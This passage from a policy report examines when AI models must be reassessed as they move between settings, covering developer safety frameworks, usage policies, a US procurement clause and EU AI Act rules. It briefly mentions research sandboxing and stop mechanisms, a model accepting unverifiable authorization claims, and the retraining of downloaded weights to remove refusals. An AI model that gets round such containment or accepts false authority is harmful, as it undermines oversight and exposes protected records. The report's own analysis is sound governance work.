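The second kind of trigger in the April 2025 version of the framework is a significant change in the conditions under which an existing model is deployed, if the change means that OpenAI's earlier reports on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably apply. The examples are letting customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), releasing its weights, and adding significant new features. A move to a closed network could arguably qualify if the earlier report relied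 on OpenAI's monitoring. But the framework applies only if a deployment has a plausible chance of reaching one of its capability thresholds and no existing safeguards report deals with the risk. Its tracked risks do not include wrong answers about benefits, however costly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework.

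The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework ties assessment more closely to capability. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new abilities or perform materially better. The framework also requires a review before large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Otherwise, supplying the same version to another customer does not trigger a new assessment.

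Capability triggers make sense because a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous wherever that person can reach it, and a developer with millions of customers cannot investigate every office that buys access. But applying these triggers still takes a lot of judgment. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if Anthropic sees or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, it decided that the model had not crossed this threshold. Mowshowitz objects to that decision, citing an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by about 1.9 times.

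### OpenAI's stage reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a review when a model changes setting. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff, and external release. It must review a model before moving it from research to staff use, and again before releasing it to customers.

Engineers call this arrangement a stage gate. Each stage has its own permitted users, tools and safeguards. Before a model moves to the next stage, a team must present evidence suited to that stage, and someone with authority must approve the move, perhaps with conditions. Otherwise a successful experiment can spread through a company simply because more people ask for access.

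Each stage requires different evidence because the risks change. During research, OpenAI concentrates on keeping models inside sandboxes (closed computing environments). Frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Those measures provide little evidence of how a model will behave once staff let it edit their code, so at the second stage OpenAI tests its alignment and monitors its behavior closely. External release adds the risk of misuse by strangers and many more chances for a rare failure.

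The same trained network could pass through all three stages, so developers sometimes reassess models even when capabilities have not increased. Anthropic also reviews models before internal deployment, according to its August Risk Report.

However, the final gate is at release. OpenAI's three stages put a consumer app, a bank and a benefits agency all under external deployment, so a model moved from one to another passes through no further gate. A developer could add gates for a few moves that remove important safeguards, such as a transfer to a network it cannot monitor. It would have less reason to add one for every new office, because it doesn't know the staff or the files there.

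How well a gate works also depends on the evidence that reviewers require. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). The company regards full safety cases as a goal it has not yet reached. Such a case would be useful in a redeployment if it named the users and safeguards its argument relied on, because the receiving institution could then see which of them it lacked.

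### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before or when deploying a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, the developer must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card. The report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of outside evaluators.

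Selling an unchanged model to a new kind of customer does not require another report. Under the law, making a model available to a third party is deployment, so a sale to a benefits agency may well qualify. But a developer must report only if the model is new or substantially modified. The statute contains no numerical test for a substantial modification, and large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide. It is unclear whether changing the filters around a model, but not its weights, would ever count.

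Large developers must also review their frameworks at least once a year and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use. Developers must generally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These duties can bring an old model back to a regulator's attention, but a county's decision to use the model for a new purpose does not trigger them.

New York's RAISE Act will add little on this point because, like California's law, it ties the transparency report to a new or substantially modified frontier model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely, and the amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its deadline for reporting safety incidents is 72 hours, which is shorter than California's.

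Companies have written separate documents for these laws. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit California's act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* goes beyond current law in places and, unlike the *Frontier Governance Framework*, does not depend on legal thresholds for computing power. Neither the legal duties nor the parts of the *Preparedness Framework* that go beyond them cover ordinary errors in a customer's decisions.

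The table applies the rules to three events.

| Event | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's 2025 framework | Google's 2025 framework | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much more capable model goes on public release | New published risk analysis | Review of capabilities and safeguards | New risk assessment | New transparency report |
| Customers gain the ability to fine-tune an existing model | No specific trigger, but the next Risk Report may cover it | New review if a severe risk is plausible and earlier reports no longer apply | New assessment if abilities or performance rise materially | New report if the result is a substantially modified model |
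| A benefits agency buys an unchanged model with the usual safeguards | Contract check if the deal is major | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

### Using a card as a baseline

Even without a new assessment, a good system card can save the benefits agency a lot of work. The agency should first check that the version and safeguards on the card match those it is buying. It could then rerun a few of the published tests on its own installation, which has different instructions and tools. If the system refuses far fewer harmful requests than the card reports, a safeguard may be missing. If it matches the published results but misreads a third of the agency's pay slips, the setup is probably sound and the new documents are more likely to be the problem. Without the published figures, the agency would struggle to tell these problems apart.

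Reviewers can also use the card to decide what to test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5, another recent model, to accept claims of authorization that it cannot verify. This may seldom matter in a personal chat. But at an agency where only some employees are allowed to open a family's file, someone should check whether the assistant will show it to anyone who claims to be a supervisor.

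But a card cannot make the agency run any of these tests. Anthropic publishes a card with each model release, and nobody has to revise it when a county moves an existing assistant to another department. The agency's managers can switch the system on whether or not they have read the card's 210 pages. A duty to pause and reconsider approval has to come from elsewhere, such as the developer's terms of sale or the laws that govern the agency.

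## Usage policies and contract terms

A usage policy sets a developer's contractual rules on what customers may do with its models. Unlike a system card, it can restrict a redeployment even when the model stays the same. For example, the county's vendor could sell its assistant for office work without difficulty, but the developer's policy could attach conditions to using the same assistant at the benefits agency.

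### How a usage policy works

Usage policies usually prohibit some uses for every customer, such as fraud and weapons development, and allow other risky uses on extra conditions. Anthropic's September 2025 policy sets such conditions for areas including law, healthcare, insurance and finance. If the model's output in these areas goes to consumers, a qualified professional must review it first, and the customer must disclose the use of AI.

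Developers also make exceptions for some types of customer. Since June 2024, Anthropic has agreed to looser terms with selected government agencies, for example to allow lawful analysis of foreign intelligence. Under its policy, Anthropic must first judge that the contract's limits and the safeguards are adequate.

A developer can enforce its usage policy most easily when customers reach the model through the developer's own servers. Automated filters scan requests and replies, and staff can examine what the filters flag. The developer can then block an answer, suspend the account or end the contract. If the customer buys through another company, that company normally has to pass the rules on to the customer.

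This monitoring works best when a forbidden use is visible in the text, as in a request for help making a nerve agent. But a request to check a pay slip against an income limit looks the same whether a caseworker reads the answer or a computer automatically sends a rejection letter, so the developer mostly has to trust the customer to keep a person in charge of the decision.

When a model runs on a customer's closed network, the developer cannot see the requests. It also cannot suspend an account that it does not host, and its filters run only if the customer installs them. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training. The developer can still sue, end the contract or withhold the next version, but only after it learns of a breach, probably from the customer or the press.

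Downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) weaken enforcement further. Anyone with a copy can run the model without an account and train it to stop refusing requests. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on an older version of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models. Meta's policy banned military use, and the company called the work unauthorized, but it could not switch the model off.

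### How four developers' policies differ

The table compares policies that the four companies issued between December 2024 and October 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so a buyer should check the version attached to its own contract.

| Developer | Consumer and business use | Decisions about people | Government and military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General bans cover both; consumer chatbots must disclose that they are AI | Professional review and disclosure in listed areas when output goes to consumers | Bans weapons development and many forms of surveillance; contracts can adjust limits for selected agencies |
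| OpenAI | One policy covers both | No automation of high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including essential government services | Bans weapons development and use; national security work needs OpenAI's approval |
| Google | One list of prohibited uses covers its generative AI products | No automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights without human supervision in areas including social welfare | No separate military rule; exceptions possible where public benefits outweigh harms |
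| Meta (Llama 4) | Anyone who downloads the model accepts the same policy | Bans unlicensed professional practice and unlawful discrimination | Bans military use and espionage, with a separate exception for the US government, some allies and their contractors |

OpenAI's and Google's policies would both allow the benefits agency's tool if a person reviewed its decisions. Anthropic's condition is harder to apply, because a tool that only caseworkers see may not count as consumer-facing.

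The human review requirement is useful, and comes closer to a re-approval trigger than anything in the developers' safety frameworks, because it depends on how the system is used rather than on the model's abilities. But customers are left to apply it themselves. None of the four policies requires an agency to measure how often the system misreads pay slips, or to tell the developer that it has started using the system to read them.

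### Permissions that changed without new tests

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses by name. OpenAI then removed that phrase but kept a ban on using its services to harm people or develop weapons. It said it wanted to allow some national security work, such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency.

In November 2024, Meta exempted US defense and national security agencies, and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir, from its ban on military use of Llama. It later extended the exemption to several allied countries. The ban otherwise remained, so a US contractor could lawfully use Llama for military planning while a company elsewhere could breach the license by using the same downloaded file that way.

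In February 2025, Google revised its 2018 AI principles, dropping a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In the new version, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law.

None of the three companies announced new tests of its models for the newly permitted uses. Google came closest by committing to rigorous testing and monitoring in its revised principles, but that commitment is general and mentions no military task. The companies may have run tests without publishing them, and a policy change does not by itself deploy a model. Still, an agency that treats a relaxed policy as a sign that the model is now good enough for the work would be relying on evidence it has not seen.

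### The US government's standard clause

A large customer can also write its own terms. The General Services Administration (GSA) arranges contracts that other US agencies use to buy goods and services. But its contracts for commercial products usually adopt the vendor's own license or terms of use, except where those terms conflict with federal law, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. An agency that bought an AI product this way would normally accept the vendor's usage policy.

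In March 2026, GSA proposed a draft clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, that would depart from this practice. The Defense Department had sought similar terms for its own contracts in a January memorandum, and was in a dispute with Anthropic over usage limits when GSA made its proposal. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable license, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". The clause would also have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's "discretionary policies", and would have overridden any conflicting commercial terms.

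The draft would have affected filters and other guardrails that operate while the model runs, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). It did not require vendors to retrain a model or alter its weights. Vendors might therefore have had to remove filters that enforced their own policies, while refusals that came from the model's training might have remained. Without its filters, the system would no longer be the one described in the developer's system card, so the draft could have widened the permitted uses while making the published test evidence less relevant to them.

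Many contractors do not control the models they sell. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes a contractor that gets access to a model through a standard online agreement it cannot negotiate. The March draft made contractors responsible for their suppliers' compliance, so this contractor would have had to promise the government rights that its supplier had not granted. The draft's default was a broad license, though an agency and a contractor could have agreed on a narrower one in an individual order.

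GSA's second draft, published on June 17, dropped the most disputed terms. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, report that it removed both the "any lawful" license and the ban on refusals. The new license was "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, as quoted in Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*. It also covered only the product's commercially available features. The clause would still override conflicting vendor terms, but without the ban on refusals, an ordinary usage policy would conflict with much less of it.

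A license tied to a scope of work could act as a re-approval trigger. If an order covered "drafting internal correspondence", an agency that wanted to use the system to screen benefit claims would need an official to agree to change the order. An order for "AI support for agency operations" would allow the new use without any further decision.

Broad purchasing agreements make vague orders more likely. In October, GSA expanded a deal that gives federal agencies 40% off usage-based prices for Claude models, with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). A bill based on the amount of text processed does not show whether that text came from meeting notes or case files.

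### The clause now in force

GSA issued a final version at the end of September, and it took effect on October 19. The clause is a "class deviation", a departure from the usual acquisition regulations that serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts.

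The final clause applies when the government buys a language model, or a product with one as a material feature, and government data passes through it. The clause takes precedence over conflicting vendor policies and terms of service (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). Vendors also have duties when a model changes (Zava, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, 2026).

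| Event | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|
| The vendor replaces or retires a model | Make reasonable efforts to offer the new model alongside the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version or 15 for a minor one |
| An outside supplier retires the model | Tell the agency within five business days of hearing from the supplier, and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available |
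| The vendor identifies a material change that weakens guardrails or makes answers less accurate | Tell the agency within seven days, and describe the change, its purpose, the evaluation and any harm found |
| The agency gives an unchanged system a new task | Nothing |

The first duty gives an agency time to compare the two models on its own work. But as Zava points out, "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee. The seven-day notice may also arrive after the change. If a vendor weakened a filter on Monday and recognized the problem on Friday, it could wait until the following Friday to tell the agency, and caseworkers might process hundreds of files in the meantime.

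The June draft also required 30 days' notice before planned material changes, such as replacing a model. Advance notice is more useful to an agency that needs to retest, because staff can keep the old approval in place while they run the tests. Vendors cannot always give advance notice of urgent security fixes, and the draft allowed later notice in emergencies.

A contractor can't give an agency more notice of a model's retirement than it receives itself. In Zava's example, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30. That left room for a 30-day trial if a contractor acted promptly, but less if the agency first had to prepare its own test cases.

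The Professional Services Council, a contractors' group, welcomed June's narrower license but found the duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable (PSC 2026). A developer may not know that a federal contractor has downloaded its model. The final clause largely solves this by passing duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data. It also leaves the contractor running the model best placed to notice a change, since a downloaded model does not update itself and whoever runs it normally makes any change to the weights.

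The government also has the right to run its own automated benchmarks on the product as configured for its staff, and to suspend use at any time. Will notes that the June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed performance problems. An agency redeploying a system could usefully exercise both rights by pausing the new use while it tests the system on real case files, but the clause does not require this.

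### Should a supplier limit a government's use?

Vendor limits can protect buyers from failures they don't know about. Developers see a model's failures in testing and across thousands of customers, and some of those failures never appear in a public document. If a developer knows that its model becomes unreliable in long unsupervised tasks, a ban on such tasks protects a buyer that could not have found the problem in a short trial. A company may also decline to sell a product for a purpose it thinks wrong, as suppliers in other industries do. The law may offer little protection when a technology is new, because legislators often write rules only after people have started using it.

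The case against giving a supplier a veto is about authority. Voters can remove a government and courts can stop it from breaking the law, but they have no such control over a software company. A veto could leave an agency unable to do something the legislature has told it to do, and the supplier might change its policy halfway through a project. Two agencies with the same legal powers could also end up able to do different things because they bought from different companies. The developer rarely knows the agency's work well, particularly when the work is secret.

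Both arguments are stronger for some limits than for others. Any buyer, whatever its legal powers, should take a ban based on test results seriously, because legal authority to use a model does not make the model reliable. The developer should be able to show those results and to lift the ban when a better model passes. If a ban is based on the company's values, there is no such test for a model to pass. The company may still refuse the sale, but it cannot fairly present the refusal as technical advice.

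Published policies seldom distinguish restrictions based on doubts about a model's reliability from those based on views about how it should be used. OpenAI, for example, restricts political campaigning even though its models can write campaign leaflets well. Its rule on high-stakes decisions probably reflects both doubts about reliability and a view that people should be accountable for such decisions. An agency that wants an exception would benefit from asking which reasons apply, because evidence of good performance can resolve only the doubts about reliability.

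Government terms can contain political preferences too. GSA's first two drafts required vendors to follow "unbiased AI principles", including a ban on favoring "ideological dogmas". Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, called that requirement technically and contractually unworkable (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). The final clause mostly drops the term and calls for reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, considers this a better balance but worries that an official could still use it to coerce a vendor. The appeal to an elected government's authority is therefore most convincing when the government relies on a law that courts can interpret, and weaker when an official relies on a broadly worded contract.

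### Permission is not evidence

This dispute is about who may permit a use. Whoever wins it, someone still has to find out whether the system works. If GSA had kept its March license, a benefits agency could have used a model to screen claims over the developer's objection, but it would still have had to measure the model's error rate on rent receipts. The same would be true if the developer had consented. The VA had already allowed clinical work with its chat tools in its hospitals before evaluating them as high-impact systems.

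Conversely, a use may be well tested but still forbidden. For example, a model may draft excellent campaign leaflets even though its developer's policy does not allow them. More testing would not lift the prohibition, so an agency with a similar problem would have to negotiate or find another supplier.

Contracts can link the two decisions. The March draft required vendors to supply, on request, the information an agency needs to complete a federal AI impact assessment. Using the testing rights in the final clause, an agency could write an order that permits one named use and requires test results from the agency's own cases before any other use is added. The vendor could then object based on those results, but the agency would make the decision. GSA's clause allows such an order but does not require one, so a federal agency's duty to test has to come from the rules that govern the agency.

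## The EU AI Act and a change of intended purpose

GSA's contract clause imposes no duty when a US agency gives an unchanged system a new task. Under the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, a new task can require a new assessment even if nobody changes the software. This applies only to uses that the Act treats as high-risk, and the rules for those uses will not take effect until December 2027 at the earliest.

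The Act assigns most of its duties to providers, which place a system on the market or put it into service under their own name, and deployers, which use it. If the county in the earlier example were in the EU, the vendor would be the provider of the office assistant and the benefits agency would be a deployer. The agency could become a provider too if it changed what the assistant was for.

### Intended purpose and high-risk uses

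Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including "the specific context and conditions of use". The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists where a provider specifies this use: the instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. If the county's vendor started advertising its office assistant as a tool for checking benefit claims, it would therefore change the assistant's intended purpose, even if the code stayed the same.

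A customer may also use a system in a way that the provider did not intend but could have expected. Under Article 3(13), this is "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The provider of a high-risk system must consider such misuse when it manages risks, but the misuse does not by itself change the intended purpose.

A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under the laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas including employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Annex III includes sorting job applicants' CVs and evaluating eligibility for public benefits, but not summarizing staff meetings.

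Providers can argue that a system in one of these areas is not high-risk because it does only narrow or preparatory work. They must document the argument, and it fails if the system profiles people.

### Conformity assessment

A conformity assessment is the process of showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The data requirement is directly relevant to redeployment because the data sets must reflect, as far as the intended purpose requires, the geographical, contextual, behavioral or functional setting in which the provider intends people to use the system. A provider with data only on typed pay slips would have trouble justifying a purpose that included phone photographs.

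For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It checks its quality management, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that the design matches the documentation. It then signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. Outside organizations called notified bodies assess many regulated products and some biometric systems.

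A new conformity assessment therefore usually means that a company reassesses its own system. No official has to approve the system before use begins, although national authorities can inspect the file later and order corrections. Providers also lack most of the technical standards meant to guide this work. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

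### When a change requires a new assessment

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system, even if the same deployer keeps using it. Under Article 3(23), a change made after the system is on the market or in service is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

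Recital 128, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, makes an exception for systems that keep learning in use, as long as the provider determined the changes in advance and assessed them. It adds that a high-risk system whose intended purpose changes should count as a new system.

The definition begins with "a change to an AI system", so a deployer could argue that using an identical system for a new purpose modifies nothing. The recital treats the change of purpose as enough, which fits the aim of the rule better, but a recital cannot override an article, and no court has yet had occasion to settle the point. Even if the deployer won the argument, it would still have to follow the provider's instructions for use, which are likely to exclude the new purpose.

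A new assessment can be partial. Under the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification leaves unaffected. CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies, cites this guidance in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

The provider's first description of a system's purpose strongly affects whether later redeployments need a new assessment. A broad purpose, such as "ranking candidates for any job", allows many redeployments without one, but the provider needs evidence for all those jobs at the start. A narrow purpose makes the first assessment cheaper, but may leave more of the later work to customers who want to use the system for something else. CERRE describes this as a strategic choice for providers.

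### How a customer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk.

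Contracts can allocate the duties differently when a system is given a new name or trademark. The original company stops being the provider of that specific system but must still help the new provider. Under amendments in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it must, where relevant, hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing and validation. A company that breaks these duties now risks a fine.

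This help would be valuable to the benefits agency, which might otherwise learn of a weakness the provider already knew about only by encountering it. But the original provider has no duty to help if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. CERRE points out that suppliers also have a separate duty to agree in writing on the necessary information and assistance, which has no such exemption, so it is unclear how far excluding a use releases a supplier from its obligations.

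The new provider appears to have no direct duty to tell the original provider about the change. A company that sells an assistant to thousands of customers may never learn that one of them uses it to choose whom to hire.

### A hiring tool extended to promotions

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a high-risk system for screening job applications. The vendor assessed it for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyzes candidates' videos.

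These changes probably amount to a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate them. Promotion is a different listed use from recruitment, and the new data and video feature could change the system's performance and risks. In that case, the retailer would become the provider and need a new conformity assessment before using the modified system. If the video feature inferred people's emotions, it could also be prohibited, because the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces with only narrow exceptions, and a conformity assessment cannot make a banned practice lawful.

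CERRE also considers smaller changes to the same tool, for which the answer is less certain.

| Change | Reason to require a new assessment | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its jobs | The vendor assessed it only for entry-level shop jobs | The use is still recruitment, with the same functions and data |
| HR retrains the model on the past year's applications | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups | The vendor may have planned for routine retraining |
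| HR changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cutoff | Different people reach the shortlist | The vendor supplied the controls for doing so |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Accuracy may change a great deal | The first assessment may have covered such updates |

Using the tool for all jobs is the closest of these to a pure redeployment. CERRE considers it ambiguous because the new use stays within a single entry in Annex III. The wording of the Act arguably favors a new assessment, however, since Article 3(23) refers to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system, and the provider assessed this one for entry-level shop jobs. There is also a practical reason for a new assessment, because evidence that the tool ranks cashiers well is only weak evidence that it ranks accountants well.

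Requiring a new assessment for every small change would discourage companies from improving their systems. CERRE therefore wants to exempt routine updates, and suggests that regulators consider checking periodically whether a series of small changes has added up to a substantial one. The same check could detect when a tool's use has expanded from shop jobs to warehouse jobs and then to management.

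A system's setting can also change when another system it relies on is updated. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and another to monitor them for deterioration afterward. The monitoring system sets its alarm thresholds partly from the risk scores. A planned update makes the scoring system more accurate for elderly patients, but the monitoring system now receives scores outside the range its provider tested and may perform worse. Neither system has clearly undergone a substantial modification, so a rule applied to each system separately could miss the problem.

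### A general assistant in the HR department

In CERRE's clearest case under Article 25(1), a company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruitment tool on it. The tool runs a job description and a batch of CVs through a prepared prompt and returns a ranked shortlist. The general system was not high-risk, but recruitment is a listed high-risk use, so the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though the underlying system is technically the same.

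Suppose the company gives the same assistant to all its employees. HR staff still rank candidates themselves, but they ask the assistant to summarize CVs, and some also ask it to compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. CERRE considers it unclear whether this use is close enough to recruitment to make the company a provider. It raises a similar doubt about university teachers who use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample answers, then grade students' work by hand.

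Summarizing a transcript looks like preparatory work. A systematic comparison of candidates is harder to defend as preparatory, because it may influence the ranking before anyone has read the CVs, and it could count as profiling. How staff use the output also matters. A recruiter who reads every CV and checks the comparison relies on the assistant much less than one who interviews only the candidates it ranks highest.

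The Act is hard to apply in such cases because a general-purpose system usually has no assessed purpose to compare a new use with. The hiring tool's conformity assessment named a purpose, so the retailer could make that comparison. Nobody has assessed the general assistant for a particular high-risk purpose, so the company has to decide whether its use now falls into a listed high-risk category. Its staff may have moved toward that category gradually over several months.

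Both possible answers have drawbacks. If an employer became a provider as soon as a recruiter used a system to compare a few candidates, many ordinary employers would have to assess systems they barely understand. But if the duty began only when a company built a dedicated tool, companies would have a reason not to build one. An employer that created a standard prompt, kept records and tested the results would become a provider, while one that let each recruiter paste CVs into a chat window might not, even though the informal use could easily be less fair to candidates.

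A sensible dividing line would be when the organization adopts the practice, for example by circulating a prompt for comparing candidates or training recruiters to use one. By that test, the VA's support for clinical use of its chat tools would have counted as a change of purpose. The Act does not state such a test, and the test would not cover widespread use that managers ignored.

AI agents make the question harder. An agent with access to a company's files and email might screen applicants as one step in a broader task, such as filling a vacancy. CERRE notes that Article 25(1) does not suit cases where nobody deliberately chose the high-risk purpose. It leaves open whether the agent's provider or the company running it should be responsible.

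### What the Commission's draft guidelines would change

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would put more responsibility on companies that sell general-purpose systems. If a provider presents a system as suitable for a wide range of tasks and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose would include those uses. The system would then be high-risk from the start, particularly if the uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

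A provider cannot exclude a use just by adding a sentence to its terms of service if the product's overall presentation, examples or positioning promote that use. For example, a ban on hiring decisions in the terms would not be enough if the company's website showed a recruiter using the system to rank applicants. The Commission wants any limits to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials, including its usage policy.

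This could affect some of the usage policies described earlier. OpenAI, for instance, allows its models to be used for high-stakes decisions if a human reviews them. Under the draft's reasoning, a general assistant sold on such terms could count as high-risk, and its provider would need a conformity assessment covering the high-risk uses it had not excluded.

Many providers would probably prefer to exclude those uses clearly. That would protect customers who don't intend to use the assistant for hiring, but a customer that wants to build a hiring tool might get less help, because a clear exclusion removes the original provider's duty to cooperate under Article 25(2). If the provider instead markets the assistant so broadly that it is already high-risk for hiring, the rule on turning an ordinary system into a high-risk one no longer applies, and the customer becomes a provider only if it rebrands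 or substantially modifies the assistant.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft ran until July 23, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The Commission does not appear to have done so by early December.

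The Commission must also issue guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modifications under *Article 96* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). These would matter more for redeployment, since they could settle the cases of the retailer's other jobs and the recruiter's chat window. The Commission does not appear to have published them either.

### Duties that depend on the deployer's setting

A system can move to another institution without a change of intended purpose. If a provider has assessed a tool for checking benefit claims nationwide, a second agency can adopt it without a new conformity assessment, even though its applicants, staff and complaint procedures may differ from the first agency's.

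Article 27 deals with some of these differences through a fundamental rights impact assessment. Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must complete one before they first use most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. So must deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment describes:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system, and how long and how often it will do so;
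- the groups of people whom the use may affect, and the specific harms they may suffer;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain.

These items closely match the definition of a deployment setting, so Article 27 is one of the few rules that directly cover a change of institution. But here too, the deployer approves its own work. It must notify the national authority of the results, but it can begin using the system without waiting for a reply.

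In similar cases, the Act allows a deployer to rely on an earlier impact assessment or on one by the system's provider, but it does not define "similar". Two agencies that process the same benefit under the same rules might reasonably share most of an assessment, but the second would still need to check who reviews the output and how applicants can challenge it. NIST's procedure for reusing a security authorization is stricter because an official at the second agency has to sign to accept the risk. If any element of the impact assessment changes or goes out of date during use, the deployer must update the assessment.

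The retailer in CERRE's example would not need such an assessment, because it is a private company that does not provide a public service. It would still have duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which already applies. The GDPR requires an organization to assess the effects on people before it processes their personal data in a way that is likely to put their rights and freedoms at high risk. The organization must review that assessment where necessary, and at least when the risk changes.

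The GDPR trigger is, for now, the strongest general one in EU law for a system that moves between civilian settings. Feeding attendance records into a hiring tool would very likely call for a review, and so would giving an AI office assistant access to benefit files. If the organization finds a high risk that it cannot reduce, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. Because the trigger depends on risk, nobody has to decide whether the system's intended purpose has changed. However, the organization itself judges whether the risk has changed, and it may not think to do so when staff gradually adopt a new use.

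The 2026 amendments let a deployer refer to its data protection assessment, or include parts of it, in the fundamental rights assessment. This should save work if the older data protection assessment describes the new use.

The Act also allows providers and prospective providers of high-risk systems to test them on real cases, alone or with deployers, before the systems go on the market or into service. They need a testing plan, registration and, in general, the informed consent of the people involved, and the authorities supervise the tests. The benefits agency could take part in such a test to compare the assistant's reading of pay slips with its caseworkers' before any family's payments depended on the assistant.

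### Military systems and civilian use

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act to the extent that people place them on the market, put them into service or use them exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it covers a private contractor as well as an army. It also applies whether or not anyone has modified the system, so a civilian chat system that moves unchanged into purely military use leaves the Act's scope.

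Under Recital 24, a military system used for another purpose, such as humanitarian work or law enforcement, comes within the Act, even if the new use is temporary. The organization that puts it to the new use should then make sure the system complies, unless it already does. A product sold for both military and civilian purposes is also covered, and its provider is responsible for compliance, though armed forces may still use it for military work.

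A military AI system that comes within the Act when it moves to civilian use is not necessarily high-risk. If an army lent its translation tool to a flood relief team, the team would probably face few duties. If a migration office borrowed the same tool to help assess asylum applications, it could be using a high-risk system, which would need a conformity assessment. The office might struggle to get the necessary evidence, because the army never had to prepare documentation under the Act and might keep its test results secret.

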